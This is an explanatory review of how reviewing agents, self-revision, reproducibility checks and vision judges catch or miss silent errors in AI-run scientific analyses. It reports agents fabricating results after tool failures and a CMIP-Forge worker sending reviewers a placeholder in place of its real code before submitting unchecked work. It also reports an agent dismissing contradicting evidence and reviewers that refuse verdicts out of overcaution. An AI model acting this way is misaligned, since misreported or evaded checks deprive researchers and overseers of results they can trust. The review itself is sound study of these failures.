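The wind diagram shows that a successful rerun is weak evidence that a result is correct. The agent removed the label for hurricane force, which was correct because no wind in the data was that strong. If it had removed the label for calm instead, the code would still have run, but every wind would have appeared one step too high on the Beaufort scale.

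### What the critic let through

The jellyfish plot's score rose from 3 to 9 out of 10 over five scorings. The last complaint was that the vertical axis had no unit, although the diversity index has none. The score went from 5 to 9 after the agent wrote "unitless" on the axis.

More seriously, the plot compares 34 diversity values from the west with 60 from the east as if they were all independent. According to the log, these values are table rows from only 11 stations in the west and 18 in the east. They appear to be samples from several depths at each station. Treating them as independent gives t = −3.39 and p = 0.0014. If further samples from a station added no information, the same means and spreads with 11 and 18 values would give t ≈ −1.9 and p ≈ 0.075. The correct p-value probably lies between these two, so the evidence for a difference may be much weaker than the plot suggests.

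Another figure in this analysis, which also scored 9, plots the abundance of one jellyfish species against water temperature and salinity. The agent had joined 94 depth samples to a table of 29 sampling events by event name alone. If that table held one abundance per event, as the count suggests, every depth at a station received the same value. In that case, the figure can't show which water layer at a station the jellyfish lived in.

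In the microplastics analysis, the agent dropped 13 of the 34 stations because they had no plastic or no valid current speed. Leaving out the stations without plastic could change the conclusion about where plastic gathers. The critic scored the resulting plot 8 and accepted it.

Pantiukhin and colleagues admit that their system can check whether the code runs, but not whether the results are scientifically correct. For example, it can't detect a needless unit conversion, or positions that are shifted because an agent used the wrong coordinate reference system (the convention that ties coordinates to places on the Earth). If the supervisor sends a task to the wrong agent, the agents further down can't notice or correct the mistake. An agent might also compute a correlation correctly and then invent a cause for it.

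Their evaluation of the search function has a related weakness, because one language model graded another's work. They wrote 100 queries and had Gemini 3 Pro Preview grade the results. The agent's iterative search scored 8.14 out of 10, against 5.46 for a single query written by a language model and 2.87 for a keyword search. The builders call this grading circular and recommend that human experts grade a sample of the queries.

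### When a repaired crash becomes a silent error

Feeding error messages back to an agent can increase the number of silent errors. Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, had six models write Python scripts for seven hydrology tasks, four times each, and compared the output with reference results. Of the 168 scripts, 111 crashed. The models then got the tracebacks and up to three repair attempts, after which 61 of the crashed scripts ran to the end. Only six of these matched the reference result. Another 16 were visibly wrong, and 39 were plausible but wrong, which raised the number of silent errors from 27 to 66.

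This is probably because a traceback shows why the code stopped but not whether the method is right. Some scripts had used a wrong method from the start but crashed before producing a result. The three most capable models produced 26 of the 39 new silent errors.

A second model would not necessarily have helped. On one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow over each month before looking for extremes, which smooths the extremes away. Escalating to another model may therefore help with a crash that persists, but do little about a mistake that most models make.

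The results were much better when the models could only combine 24 tools that experts had written. Of 168 runs, 137 matched the reference at the first attempt. The first attempts produced eight silent errors, and repairs added none. But a referee of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* pointed out in the public review that if the reference results came from the same tools, the comparison might miss errors in the tools. The referee also asked whether harmless rounding differences had counted as silent errors, because success required an exact match. So the figures may overstate the difference between the two methods, though rounding does not explain mistakes like the monthly averages.

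Faults that produce no clear error message are especially risky. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with tools that were made to fail, and found that in 6% to 26% of runs the agent confidently stated an invented result. When a tool refused a request outright, agents mostly reported the failure honestly, but when it returned partial data, they fabricated results in up to 38% of runs. By this measure, the refused depth in the microplastics analysis was a fairly safe kind of fault. The 83 missing temperatures were a riskier kind, which the agent handled well.

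### Reviewers that look at the method

*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's next system, which analyses climate model output and has more checks on scientific content. Before the agent's code runs, a program blocks it if it fills a variable named after a climate model with random numbers, and warns about averages that ignore how grid cells shrink towards the poles. Each run then prints the minimum, mean and maximum of its results. Two reviewing agents, which use language models from different developers, receive these values along with the code and plots.

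The reviewers caught at least one error that could not have shown up in a traceback. The agent had ranked ten climate models by how well the timing of their El Niño variability matched observations. These simulations aren't designed to reproduce the dates of real events, so the ranking partly reflected chance. After the review, the agent compared the overall distribution of the variability instead, and other models ranked highest.

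The review also did harm. Reviewers sometimes invented physical constraints, and when both made the same false objection, the worker agent changed correct code. In four of the seven demonstrations, the worker acknowledged a request for changes but never resubmitted the corrected code. In another demonstration, the worker sent the reviewers a placeholder instead of its real code, and when both rejected it, the worker wrote up the final answer anyway. By then it had run the real analysis, which neither reviewer had checked.

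At least one mistake remained in the published results. To project global temperature, the agent chose five of ten climate models, including one that ranked seventh on the agent's own measure. Pantiukhin and colleagues disclose all this, but they don't count how often the reviewers were right, so it is unclear whether the review did more good than harm. Finding out would require controlled tests with and without review.

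### Repairing the data instead

Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, argue that many silent errors begin with the data. Archives already try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable (the FAIR principles), but FAIR data are still prepared for readers with expert knowledge. On *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark of Earth-science tasks, agents were much better at using tools than at reaching the correct final answer. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, more than 84% of the numerical results fell outside the allowed tolerance.

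Their proposal, AWARE, would attach the missing knowledge to each dataset in a form that software can read. The letters stand for five requirements:

- **Actionable:** an agent can obtain the data and the licence without a human clicking through a website.
- **Well-described:** names, units, calendars and grids follow checked standards, and the description lists known defects.
- **Auditable:** each version has a permanent identity and a record of its origin.
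- **Recipe-equipped:** the data come with tested instructions for loading and handling them.
- **Epistemically labelled:** the data carry a label that distinguishes, for example, measurements from simulations and states what they may be compared with.

One of the group's systems made an error that the last requirement might have prevented. It subtracted a reanalysis of the past from a climate model's simulation of the future and interpreted the difference as climate change. If a model is always 1 °C too warm and projects 3 °C of warming, this subtraction gives 4 °C. Subtracting the model's own simulation of the past gives 3 °C, because the bias cancels. Both datasets were correct and met the FAIR principles, so checking either file would not have revealed the error.

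Better descriptions only help if agents act on them. Zhou and colleagues describe a silent error in which GPT-5's script found the variable for grid-cell area but didn't account for how much of each cell was land. The averages were within 1% to 2% of the reference, close enough to pass a visual check. The agents that wrote free code had the same information about the data as those that used the tested tools, so the large gain can't have come from better descriptions. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore want tested tools and automatic checks to enforce the rules.

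AWARE has not been tested. The proposed experiment would keep the agent, model and tools the same, and compare ordinary FAIR data with an AWARE version on new tasks. It would count silent errors and false alarms, and measure the work of writing the descriptions. That work could be considerable, since experts would have to write down and maintain knowledge that research groups now pass on informally, and they could get it wrong. In one of the group's systems, the unit stated in a model's precipitation files was incorrect, and the code still contains two earlier, contradictory interpretations of the same files.

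### Proving the reasoning

In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, the chemists Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) use the proof assistant Lean 4 to check that an agent's answer follows from its assumptions. The agent turns a scientific question into a mathematical model, lists its assumptions and writes a proof of the answer. Once Lean accepts the proof, a human reads the assumptions and the conclusion, and sends the work back if they are unreasonable.

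Two agents, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each completed four small tasks this way. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and the human had to read 16 to 97 of those lines.

In one task, somebody has drawn ten balls from a box of 50, and all were black. In similar boxes, the share of black balls averages 75% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The question is how likely the next ball is to be black. Both agents assumed that the number of black balls follows a beta-binomial distribution, a standard choice for such counts. The mean and standard deviation fix its two parameters at 21.3 and 7.1, and the ten black balls raise the first by ten, so the probability is

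(21.3 + 10) / (21.3 + 7.1 + 10) = 313/384 ≈ 0.815.

The question doesn't determine that distribution. If 7 of every 24 boxes start with 30 black balls, 15 with 40 and 2 with 45, the mean and standard deviation are the same as before, but the probability is about 0.789. Lean could certify this answer or the earlier one.

The assumptions matter more in the other tasks. In one, both agents derived that coffee at 90 °C in a room at 20 °C cools to 60 °C in a time equal to ln(7/4) divided by the cooling rate. The agent that ignored the heat stored in the mug got about 22 minutes, while the one that included it got 30 to 32 minutes. In another task, the agents estimated the number of fish in a simulated lake, and one got about 5,870 and the other about 3,390. The first agent's estimate varied from about 2,830 to 17,100 depending on its assumption about how easily surveys detect fish. The human accepted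 both answers.

A proof also leaves the data unchecked. In the example of the ten stations, an agent could enter the tenth reading as 30.2 °C and prove that the mean is 6.62 °C. Every step would be valid, but the error would be in the assumptions, and a human would have to notice it. That would be harder in a real dataset, which may contain millions of readings. Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge that the results may be wrong if the model or the data are wrong. Their four tasks needed little data, and they didn't test how often a reviewer approves a bad assumption.

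### What a repair log leaves out

These reports are good evidence that the checks are feasible. An agent can read a data service's rejection message and correct its request, a vision model can find a legend that hides part of a map, and Lean can check the steps of a simple scientific argument.

These reports can't show how many errors the checks missed. PANGAEA GPT's recovery rate of five out of five counts only the errors that the system detected. If the four analyses also contained five silent errors, the system would have caught half of all errors, and its log would look the same.

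Kuznetsov and colleagues come closest to filling this gap with a catalogue of 28 incidents from four of their group's systems. Three are from PANGAEA GPT, whose search returned data from the wrong hemisphere, the wrong ocean and the wrong decade. In another system, a biodiversity query swapped latitude and longitude for more than two years. When the swap returned a deep-sea fish for a question about an inland garden, the language model generated the explanation that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". The wrong answers repeatedly passed casual review until somebody inspected the code. The builders warn against inferring error rates from the catalogue, which can only contain errors that somebody found.

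## Controlled comparisons: does a reviewing agent catch errors?

Several groups of researchers have compared results on the same tasks with and without a review step. Most used exam questions, puzzles or short data problems, because those come with answer keys. The comparisons show fairly clearly when review helps, but less clearly how much it would help with a new dataset.

### The reflection loop

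Most reviewing agents run some version of a loop that researchers call reflection:

1. An agent writes a draft, which may be an answer, a script or a whole analysis.
2. A critic reads the draft and lists its faults.
3. The agent revises the draft to remove those faults.
4. The loop stops if the critic approves the new draft or if the number of rounds has reached a limit. Otherwise the critic reads the new draft and the loop continues.

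A loop that stops at its limit may deliver a draft to which the critic still objects, so "reviewed" does not always mean "approved".

How much the loop can fix depends on what information the critic has that the agent lacked when it wrote the draft. In the example of the ten coastal stations, one of which reports in Fahrenheit, a model that criticises its own draft has no new evidence, only another chance to flag 30.2 as an odd winter reading. A different model misses somewhat different errors, although models have many errors in common. In a debate, several agents read and argue over one another's answers, which adds objections and alternatives but no new evidence about the sea. A critic that can run code can get new evidence by printing the readings, comparing each station with its neighbours, or opening the data file and finding the unit column.

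### Second thoughts without new evidence

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, in which an agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads these notes before the next one. Reflexion improved the agents' results, but the agents could observe whether an attempt had succeeded. *Viva La Vida* (2026), on a team of agents that searches for mathematical proofs, notes that an open problem supplies no such signal. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when nobody told them whether they were right. Some of the gains that others had reported also depended on access to the correct answers, according to Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*

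Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, repeated this kind of test with 29 open-weight models. Each model answered a question, then saw its answer again with an instruction to reconsider it. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, the change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate,

where the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Two of Zhang's cases show how much depends on a.

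| | Llama 3.1 8B, school arithmetic | Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Revision lowered the larger model's score because it had many more right answers to lose, even though it spoiled a far smaller share of them than the smaller model did and corrected the same share of wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises the larger model's score only if fewer than about 87% of its first answers are right. The smaller model's gain may be partly an artefact of scoring, since its starting score of 17.4% is very low for school arithmetic, and Zhang warns that the way a program extracts the answer from a model's text can alter such scores.

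Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations. Zhang tried five wordings of the instruction on the reading questions, and all of them lowered average accuracy. A neutral wording lowered it least, while the more forceful instructions to switch answers made more right answers wrong than they corrected.

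Scientific analyses leave more room for improvement than these reading questions. If about half of the analyses were right at first, as in the executed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, a reviewer with the larger Llama's rates would raise accuracy by about 15 points. But a silent error in a long analysis is probably much harder to find than a misread paragraph, so a 35% recovery rate may be far too optimistic.

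Zhang also tested a small classifier that used the first answer to decide whether to revise it. On the reading questions, one Qwen model scored 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% with the classifier. On the causal questions, another Qwen model rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it always revised, but stayed at 56.1% with the classifier. A team that wants to revise selectively would therefore have to test its rule on each kind of task, which again requires known answers.

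Stav and colleagues found better results on tasks where a model can check an answer by itself. They gave five models logic puzzles that require choosing true or false for each variable so that a formula comes out true. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked just by substituting the values. When the models reviewed their answers, this removed 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed right answers to wrong ones on more than 2.1% of the puzzles. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. But on expert-level multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its answer on 10.6% of the questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%, so its accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point.

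The same difference applies to data analysis. An agent can check from the request alone whether its plot covers the years the user asked for, but it can't tell by rereading its own script whether a column is in Celsius.

Recent results are more favourable to self-review than those from 2023, but mostly for weaker models. Stav and colleagues found that a second look improved the pooled results of their five models on every benchmark, though the strongest model gained only one or two points on most of the reasoning questions. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models, which already work through a problem before answering, gain little from self-correction and take much longer. Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do. A strong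 model has probably already removed the errors it can easily see, so a second look helps it less.

### When the reviewer answers "uncertain"

Reviewers of scientific claims often have a third option besides accepting or rejecting them. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested what happens when agents have that option too. In its pipelines, agents propose a claim, criticise it and try to refute it before giving a verdict. The researchers ran five models on three kinds of task: checking biomedical claims, judging the results of simulated statistical experiments, and deciding whether an idea was new.

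The comparison tested whether the pipelines lowered the false-discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. Instead, the pipelines greatly increased the number of true claims the models failed to accept. Models answered "uncertain" rather than give a verdict that might be wrong, and in many conditions they accepted no claims at all, which left the false-discovery rate undefined.

This rate can mislead when a reviewer accepts few claims. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are true. A reviewer that accepts 50 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones has a false-discovery rate of 10/60, or about 17%. Another reviewer accepts a single claim, which happens to be true, and calls the other 99 uncertain, leaving them for someone else to check. Its rate is 0%, although it has missed 59 of the 60 true claims. If it had accepted nothing, its rate would be undefined (0/0). A summary that counts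 such cases as zero, or leaves them out of the average, makes the reviewer that accepts the fewest claims look the most reliable.

"Uncertain" can be the right answer when the data are weak. To tell justified caution from evasion, a reader also needs at least the share of claims on which the reviewer gave a verdict and the share of true claims it accepted.

The models erred in different directions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious in the pipeline, while GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false-discovery rate of 0.75. When a reviewer accepts almost everything, its false-discovery rate is close to the share of false claims in the test, so the figure suggests that about three quarters of the claims were false and that GPT-5.4 filtered out hardly any of them. Repeated self-refinement raised the false-discovery rate in all five models. The researchers conclude that pipeline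 design alone can't remove such biases. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one family of pipelines, but the results do show that changing a reviewer's underlying model can change how strict the reviewer is.

Changing the instructions can shift a reviewer's strictness just as much. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), twelve models judged 1,099 research proposals, which the researchers had labelled as sound or unsound using peer reviewers' scores from another machine-learning conference. With ordinary instructions, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. With instructions to be harsh, those rates fell to 36.2% and 19.9%. Two models approved no unsound proposals and almost no sound ones.

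Suppose a reviewer with these rates checked 1,000 analyses, of which 400 were wrong. The lenient version would pass 847, and 35% of those would be wrong. The harsh version would pass 297, and 27% of those would be wrong. That is a fairly modest improvement, and the harsh version would also reject 383 of the 600 correct analyses. The drop in false approvals from 74% to 20% overstates how much better the reviewer became, because most of it came from rejecting more often. The exact numbers may not carry over, since judging a proposal is a different task from checking an analysis.

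### Reproducible is not the same as correct

*AIRepr* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a reviewer that redoes the analysis instead of commenting on it. An analyst model solves a data problem, writing code and a description of its steps, called a workflow. An inspector model gets the workflow and the location of the data files, but not the analyst's code, and writes its own code from the workflow. If the two programs lead to the same conclusion, the analysis counts as reproducible.

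The Fahrenheit station shows that whether an inspector can reproduce an analysis doesn't establish whether it is correct. If the workflow says "average the temperature column", the inspector does so and gets the same wrong answer as the analyst, 6.62 °C. If the analyst's code converts the tenth reading to Celsius but the workflow doesn't mention it, the analyst gets the correct 3.5 °C, but the inspector still gets 6.62 °C and can't reproduce the result.

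Zeng and colleagues tested five analyst models and three inspectors on 1,032 tasks from three benchmarks. With a standard prompt, reproducible analyses were right 64.4% of the time on average, compared with 53.5% for irreproducible ones (excluding code that did not run). Reproducibility is some evidence of correctness, but more than a third of the reproducible analyses were wrong.

The gap was wider on DiscoveryBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, which takes its problems from real scientific work. When OpenAI's o3-mini could revise its analysis after a failed inspection, 71.6% of its analyses were reproducible. No model got more than 35.6% of the tasks right with any prompt, so at least half of o3-mini's reproducible analyses were wrong, even if all its correct ones were reproducible. Two human analysts spent about 240 hours on the same tasks. They got 66.5% right, and 66.5% of their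 analyses were reproducible, so reproducibility alone would rank them below o3-mini.

The benchmarks accept only set answers, so some answers marked wrong may be defensible. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that the analyst and the inspector can make the same mistake. They intend the inspection to prepare the work for a human reviewer, who can then judge the method from the workflow without reading the code.

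Inspection seems useful for checking whether a workflow matches the code. Of the workflows that failed inspection, 49.9% left out something the code did, 33.0% described a step differently from the code, and 17.0% contained steps the code did not carry out. A human who read only those workflows would have judged a different analysis from the one that was run. Letting the analyst revise after a failed inspection reduced all three kinds of mismatch. It also raised accuracy on the revised tasks by an average of 4.15%, though part of this gain may come from having a second attempt. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher on both measures. However, a workflow that accurately describes a wrong method will still pass inspection.

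### Critics that can run tests

A critic that runs its own tests on the data can discover things that neither the draft nor the workflow contains, if it thinks of the right test. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha et al., 2025) measured how often models manage this, using incorrect solutions to programming competition problems. The critic had to find an input on which the program fails, and human experts had already shown that one existed. Even when it could run code, o3-mini found such an input for fewer than 9% of the incorrect solutions, although its rating implied that it could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch. The model is old now, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that is good at doing an analysis is also good at finding errors in someone else's.

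Other systems use a language model to propose objections and a statistical test to judge them. In *CriticAL* (2024), an LLM suggests ways in which a scientific model might fail to match a dataset, and a significance test decides whether each discrepancy is larger than chance would produce. The method was tested on artificial pairs of models and datasets, some with a real mismatch and some without. Among the pairs without one, the false alarm rate closely followed the chosen significance threshold and was about 5% at a threshold of 5%, so users can control how often the system raises false alarms, which they can't do this way with a critic that only reads and comments.

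POPPER, the system described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, tests hypotheses rather than models. Its agents work out what else would have to be true if a hypothesis held, then design and run experiments that could refute it. The system combines the results of successive tests in a way that limits how often it accepts a false hypothesis. The researchers report good error control in six fields, including biology and economics.

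These guarantees protect only against false alarms due to chance. If an agent reads oxygen in the wrong unit, the numbers may differ from the expected ones by far more than chance would allow, and the test will confirm a discrepancy that the unit error created. A limit on false alarms also does not cover errors for which nobody proposed a test.

### What 25,000 runs found

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, including molecular simulation, atomic force microscopy, planning chemical syntheses and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The runs combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds, the programs that prompt a model, pass its requests to tools and return the results. The experiment may seem to show that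 adding agents is hardly worth the effort.

To separate the influences on success, they tested each model on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires, then fitted a statistical model that predicted success from these abilities, the task and the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The 41.4% is the share for measured reasoning ability, which differs between domains as well as between models, so the abstract is imprecise in attributing it to "the base model".

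They also examined how the agents reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and its labels matched human experts' labels 95.7% of the time on 25 runs. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the sample covered 619 tasks. The agent ignored evidence at least once in 68% of them, made a claim without testing it in 53%, and changed its mind because evidence contradicted it in only 26%.

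The 68% is the rate at which agents ignored evidence, not their error rate. They ignored it most often (82%) in tasks with a fixed procedure, where they were most successful, and least often (60%) in tasks where they had to form and test hypotheses. Ignoring a tool's output may do no harm when the next step is obvious, but it matters more when the output contradicts the conclusion. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra and proposed an isopropyl ester. A simulation of this molecule predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the discrepancy to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester.

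### Does this count against adding reviewers?

We can infer little about reviewers from the 1.5%, because neither scaffold included a reviewing agent. One scaffold was ReAct, in which the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text, and the other used a structured format for tool requests. Ríos-García and colleagues state that their evaluation did not cover debate, specialist agents or other elaborate designs.

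The share of variance a factor explains also depends on how different its options are. If runs are split evenly between two scaffolds whose average success differs by d percentage points, the choice of scaffold contributes d²/4 to the variance. Two scaffolds 4 points apart contribute 4, while a reviewer that raised success by 20 points would contribute 100. Two similar scaffolds were bound to explain little compared with three models as different as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

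Ríos-García and colleagues nevertheless argue that better scaffolds alone can't repair the reasoning. They also started some runs with the first steps of an earlier, successful run. In tasks with a fixed procedure, one or two good steps were enough to improve the results. In identifying ions or molecules, and in planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received almost the whole successful run. Since a few correct steps didn't help agents in these tasks, a vague comment from a critic probably won't either.

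But a specific objection at the end helps in a different way from a good start. In the ester case, the transcript already stated the contradiction plainly, so a reviewer only had to notice it and reject the answer. It might not have done so, particularly if it used the same model, which had found the contradiction and then dismissed it. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt reviewers that reread the same evidence with the same model. It did not test reviewers that use other models, run new checks or can block a result.

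### How checking fails inside teams

Studies of multi-agent teams with reviewers often find the fault in the checking itself. The best-known classification of failures is MAST, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *MASIF* (2026), they examined 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that 23.5% of the failures concerned verification. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of all failures, and checks that approved something wrong made up 9.1%. These figures are rough, since *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages changed between revisions of MAST.

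*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that better models alone will not solve these problems, because even capable individuals fail in a badly organised group. This is compatible with the results of Ríos-García and colleagues, since a single agent with a simple scaffold depends mostly on its model, while a team can also fail when its agents hand over work or check it.

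*Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST to its own agents' runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of this difference is expected, because an agent that ends with a wrong answer has usually approved it. But verification also went wrong in about half of the successful runs with Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the check works.

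Agents also have to act on the errors they find. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends MAST to teams whose agents work for different people and keep some information private. One of its categories, "detection without consequence", covers cases where an agent notices a problem but the team carries on anyway. This happened within a single agent in the ester case, and within a team when the CMIP-Forge worker never resubmitted its corrected code. The categories also include relying on another agent's confirmation without checking it.

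Debate can lead a team to abandon a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting question on which one side of the team had the right view and gave it up under criticism from the others. On another question, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These two cases don't show how often such failures happen, but a team that keeps only the final consensus would have no record of them.

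In *Viva La Vida*, the verifier made the opposite mistake and rejected correct proofs because of two design choices that each seem prudent. A proof needed every reviewer's approval, and a technical error during a review counted as a rejection. With three reviewers and a 5% chance of such an error in each review, about 14% of correct proofs would fail for no mathematical reason. The system also kept its critiques in memory to guide later attempts, so mistaken objections could steer the agents away from sound work. Recording a review as "not reviewed" when it hit a technical error would prevent those errors from counting as rejections.

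## Experiments on plots: can a vision model see that a result is wrong?

A critic that rereads an agent's code or text has little information that the agent didn't have. A plot can add some, because a mistake that is hard to find in 200 lines of code may show up as a spike, a gap or a curve of the wrong shape. Scientists check their own work by looking at plots, and several agent teams now try to do the same with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Asking such a model questions about an image is called visual question answering.

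A vision model can be asked about how a plot is drawn (does the vertical axis have a unit?) or about the science it shows (is the highest peak where theory puts it?). PANGAEA GPT's figure critic mainly checks the drawing. The cosmology system CMBAgent checks both (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025, *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities*).

### A judge that doesn't see the code

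In CMBAgent, a group of four agents writes and runs the code. Each new plot from this group sets off a check:

1. GPT-4o reads the task and writes a rubric, a list of criteria that the plot has to meet. The criteria for clarity, completeness and presentation are the same for every plot. Those for scientific accuracy are new each time, and list the features the plot should show, where they should lie and what a deviation would mean.
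2. A plot judge, which is a vision-language model, compares the image with the rubric. It answers "continue" or "retry", and with "retry" it lists the problems.
3. A plot debugger reads this list together with the code, looks for the underlying cause and proposes changes to particular lines.
4. The coding agents receive the faulty code, the problems and the proposed fixes, and draw the plot again for the judge.

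The judge never sees the code, so it can't be misled by a plausible script or a confident comment. The coding agents don't see the rubric, which should make it harder for them to satisfy the criteria without correcting the analysis. They are also instructed to add aids for the judge, such as a theoretical curve drawn over the data.

Gandhi and colleagues demonstrate the loop on the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky, and its power spectrum shows how strong the variation is at each angular scale. A number called the multipole, ℓ, stands for the scale, and a larger ℓ means smaller patches of sky. Cosmologists usually plot

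D_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1) C_ℓ / 2π,

where C_ℓ is the raw power. CMBAgent had to compute this curve with a standard program, CAMB, and plot it. CAMB's function already returns D_ℓ, but the agents' script multiplied the result by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π a second time. The script ran without an error message.

At ℓ = 220 the extra factor is 220 × 221 / 2π, or about 7,700. According to the rubric, the first peak should have been near ℓ = 220 with a height of about 5,600 μK² (millionths of a degree, squared), but the faulty curve would have reached about 43 million μK² there. The factor grows with ℓ, reaching about 129,000 at ℓ = 900, so the mistake changed the curve's shape as well as its height. The judge reported that the peaks were far too high, that the first had moved to about ℓ = 900 and that their relative heights were wrong. The debugger traced these errors to line 29 of the script, and the corrected plot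 passed.

The judge probably misread the plot slightly. The extra factor moves the first peak only a little but makes the later peaks much taller, so the peak near 900 was most likely a later one. The misreading did no harm, since the debugger had the code and the judge only needed to notice that something was wrong.

However, the task nearly had an answer key, because cosmologists know this curve very well and the request fixed the parameters that determine it. The rubric-writing prompt sensibly limits the rubric to features the model is confident about, but this means the scientific part of the rubric shrinks as the result becomes less familiar. For a really new result, the judge may have little to check beyond labels and legibility.

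A rubric can also be wrong. In the prompt's worked example, a star cluster that looks bluer than expected may have a higher metal content, but metals actually make such stars redder. A judge that applied a rule like this could send back a correct plot, and the debugger would then look for a fault in correct code.

### What seven or eight tasks out of ten establish

CMBAgent also has a discovery mode, in which an unexpected feature in a plot leads to new experiments instead of debugging. Gandhi and colleagues tested this mode on ten tasks. Each task paired a simple model with a dataset that the researchers had generated from a different model, and the system had to detect the mismatch and identify the better model.

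In one task, the simple model described a spectral line, the light a gas emits around one wavelength, as a single bell curve. The plot showed a dip in the middle of the line, and the differences between the data and the fit formed a W shape and reached 15 times the noise. The system then fitted five candidate models and chose the right one, in which some of the gas absorbs light from the rest.

| Version of the system | Tasks solved out of ten |
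|---|---|
| Coding agents with no feedback on the result | 2 to 3 |
| CMBAgent reading printed statistics | 4 to 5 |
| CMBAgent looking at plots | 7 to 8 |

All versions attempted the same ten tasks, so we can compare them task by task. With GPT-4o as the judge, CMBAgent solved five tasks from text, and the same five plus two more from plots. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, it solved three more tasks from plots than from text, and again lost none.

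If vision made no difference, any task on which two versions differ would be equally likely to favour either one. Three such tasks would all favour the same version with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, and two would with probability 0.5, so a gap of two or three tasks in ten is weak evidence. The text-only versions also solved six different tasks between them, so vision added only two that none of them had solved: an oscillator whose frequency drifts and a spectral line with several close components.

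The evidence for an advantage over coding agents without feedback is stronger. With GPT-4.1 writing the code in both cases, the version with Gemini's vision solved every task that the coding agents solved alone, plus six more. If the two versions were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur only about 3% of the time. But the advantage came from the whole workflow of proposing and comparing models, and vision was only one part of that. Gandhi and colleagues call the results an initial proof of concept and want a larger benchmark.

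The ten tasks also tested whether the system notices a model that doesn't fit the data, rather than a mistake in its own code. The power spectrum is the only case that provides evidence for the correction loop.

### How well a judge does with the right plot in front of it

Some benchmarks give the judge a correct plot for comparison, which shows how good a judge can be under favourable conditions. *AstroVisBench* (Joseph, Husain and colleagues, 2025) contains 864 tasks taken from 110 tutorial notebooks written by astronomical institutes. Half of the tasks are to process data and half are to draw a plot. A vision-language model receives each plot along with the correct one and the code for both, and reports no error, a minor error or a major error.

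On 30 tasks, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.82 with the average ratings of five astronomers. The astronomers agreed only moderately with each other (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so no judge could have matched them all. Gandhi and colleagues point out that a team can't use such a judge on a new analysis, because nobody has the correct plot yet.

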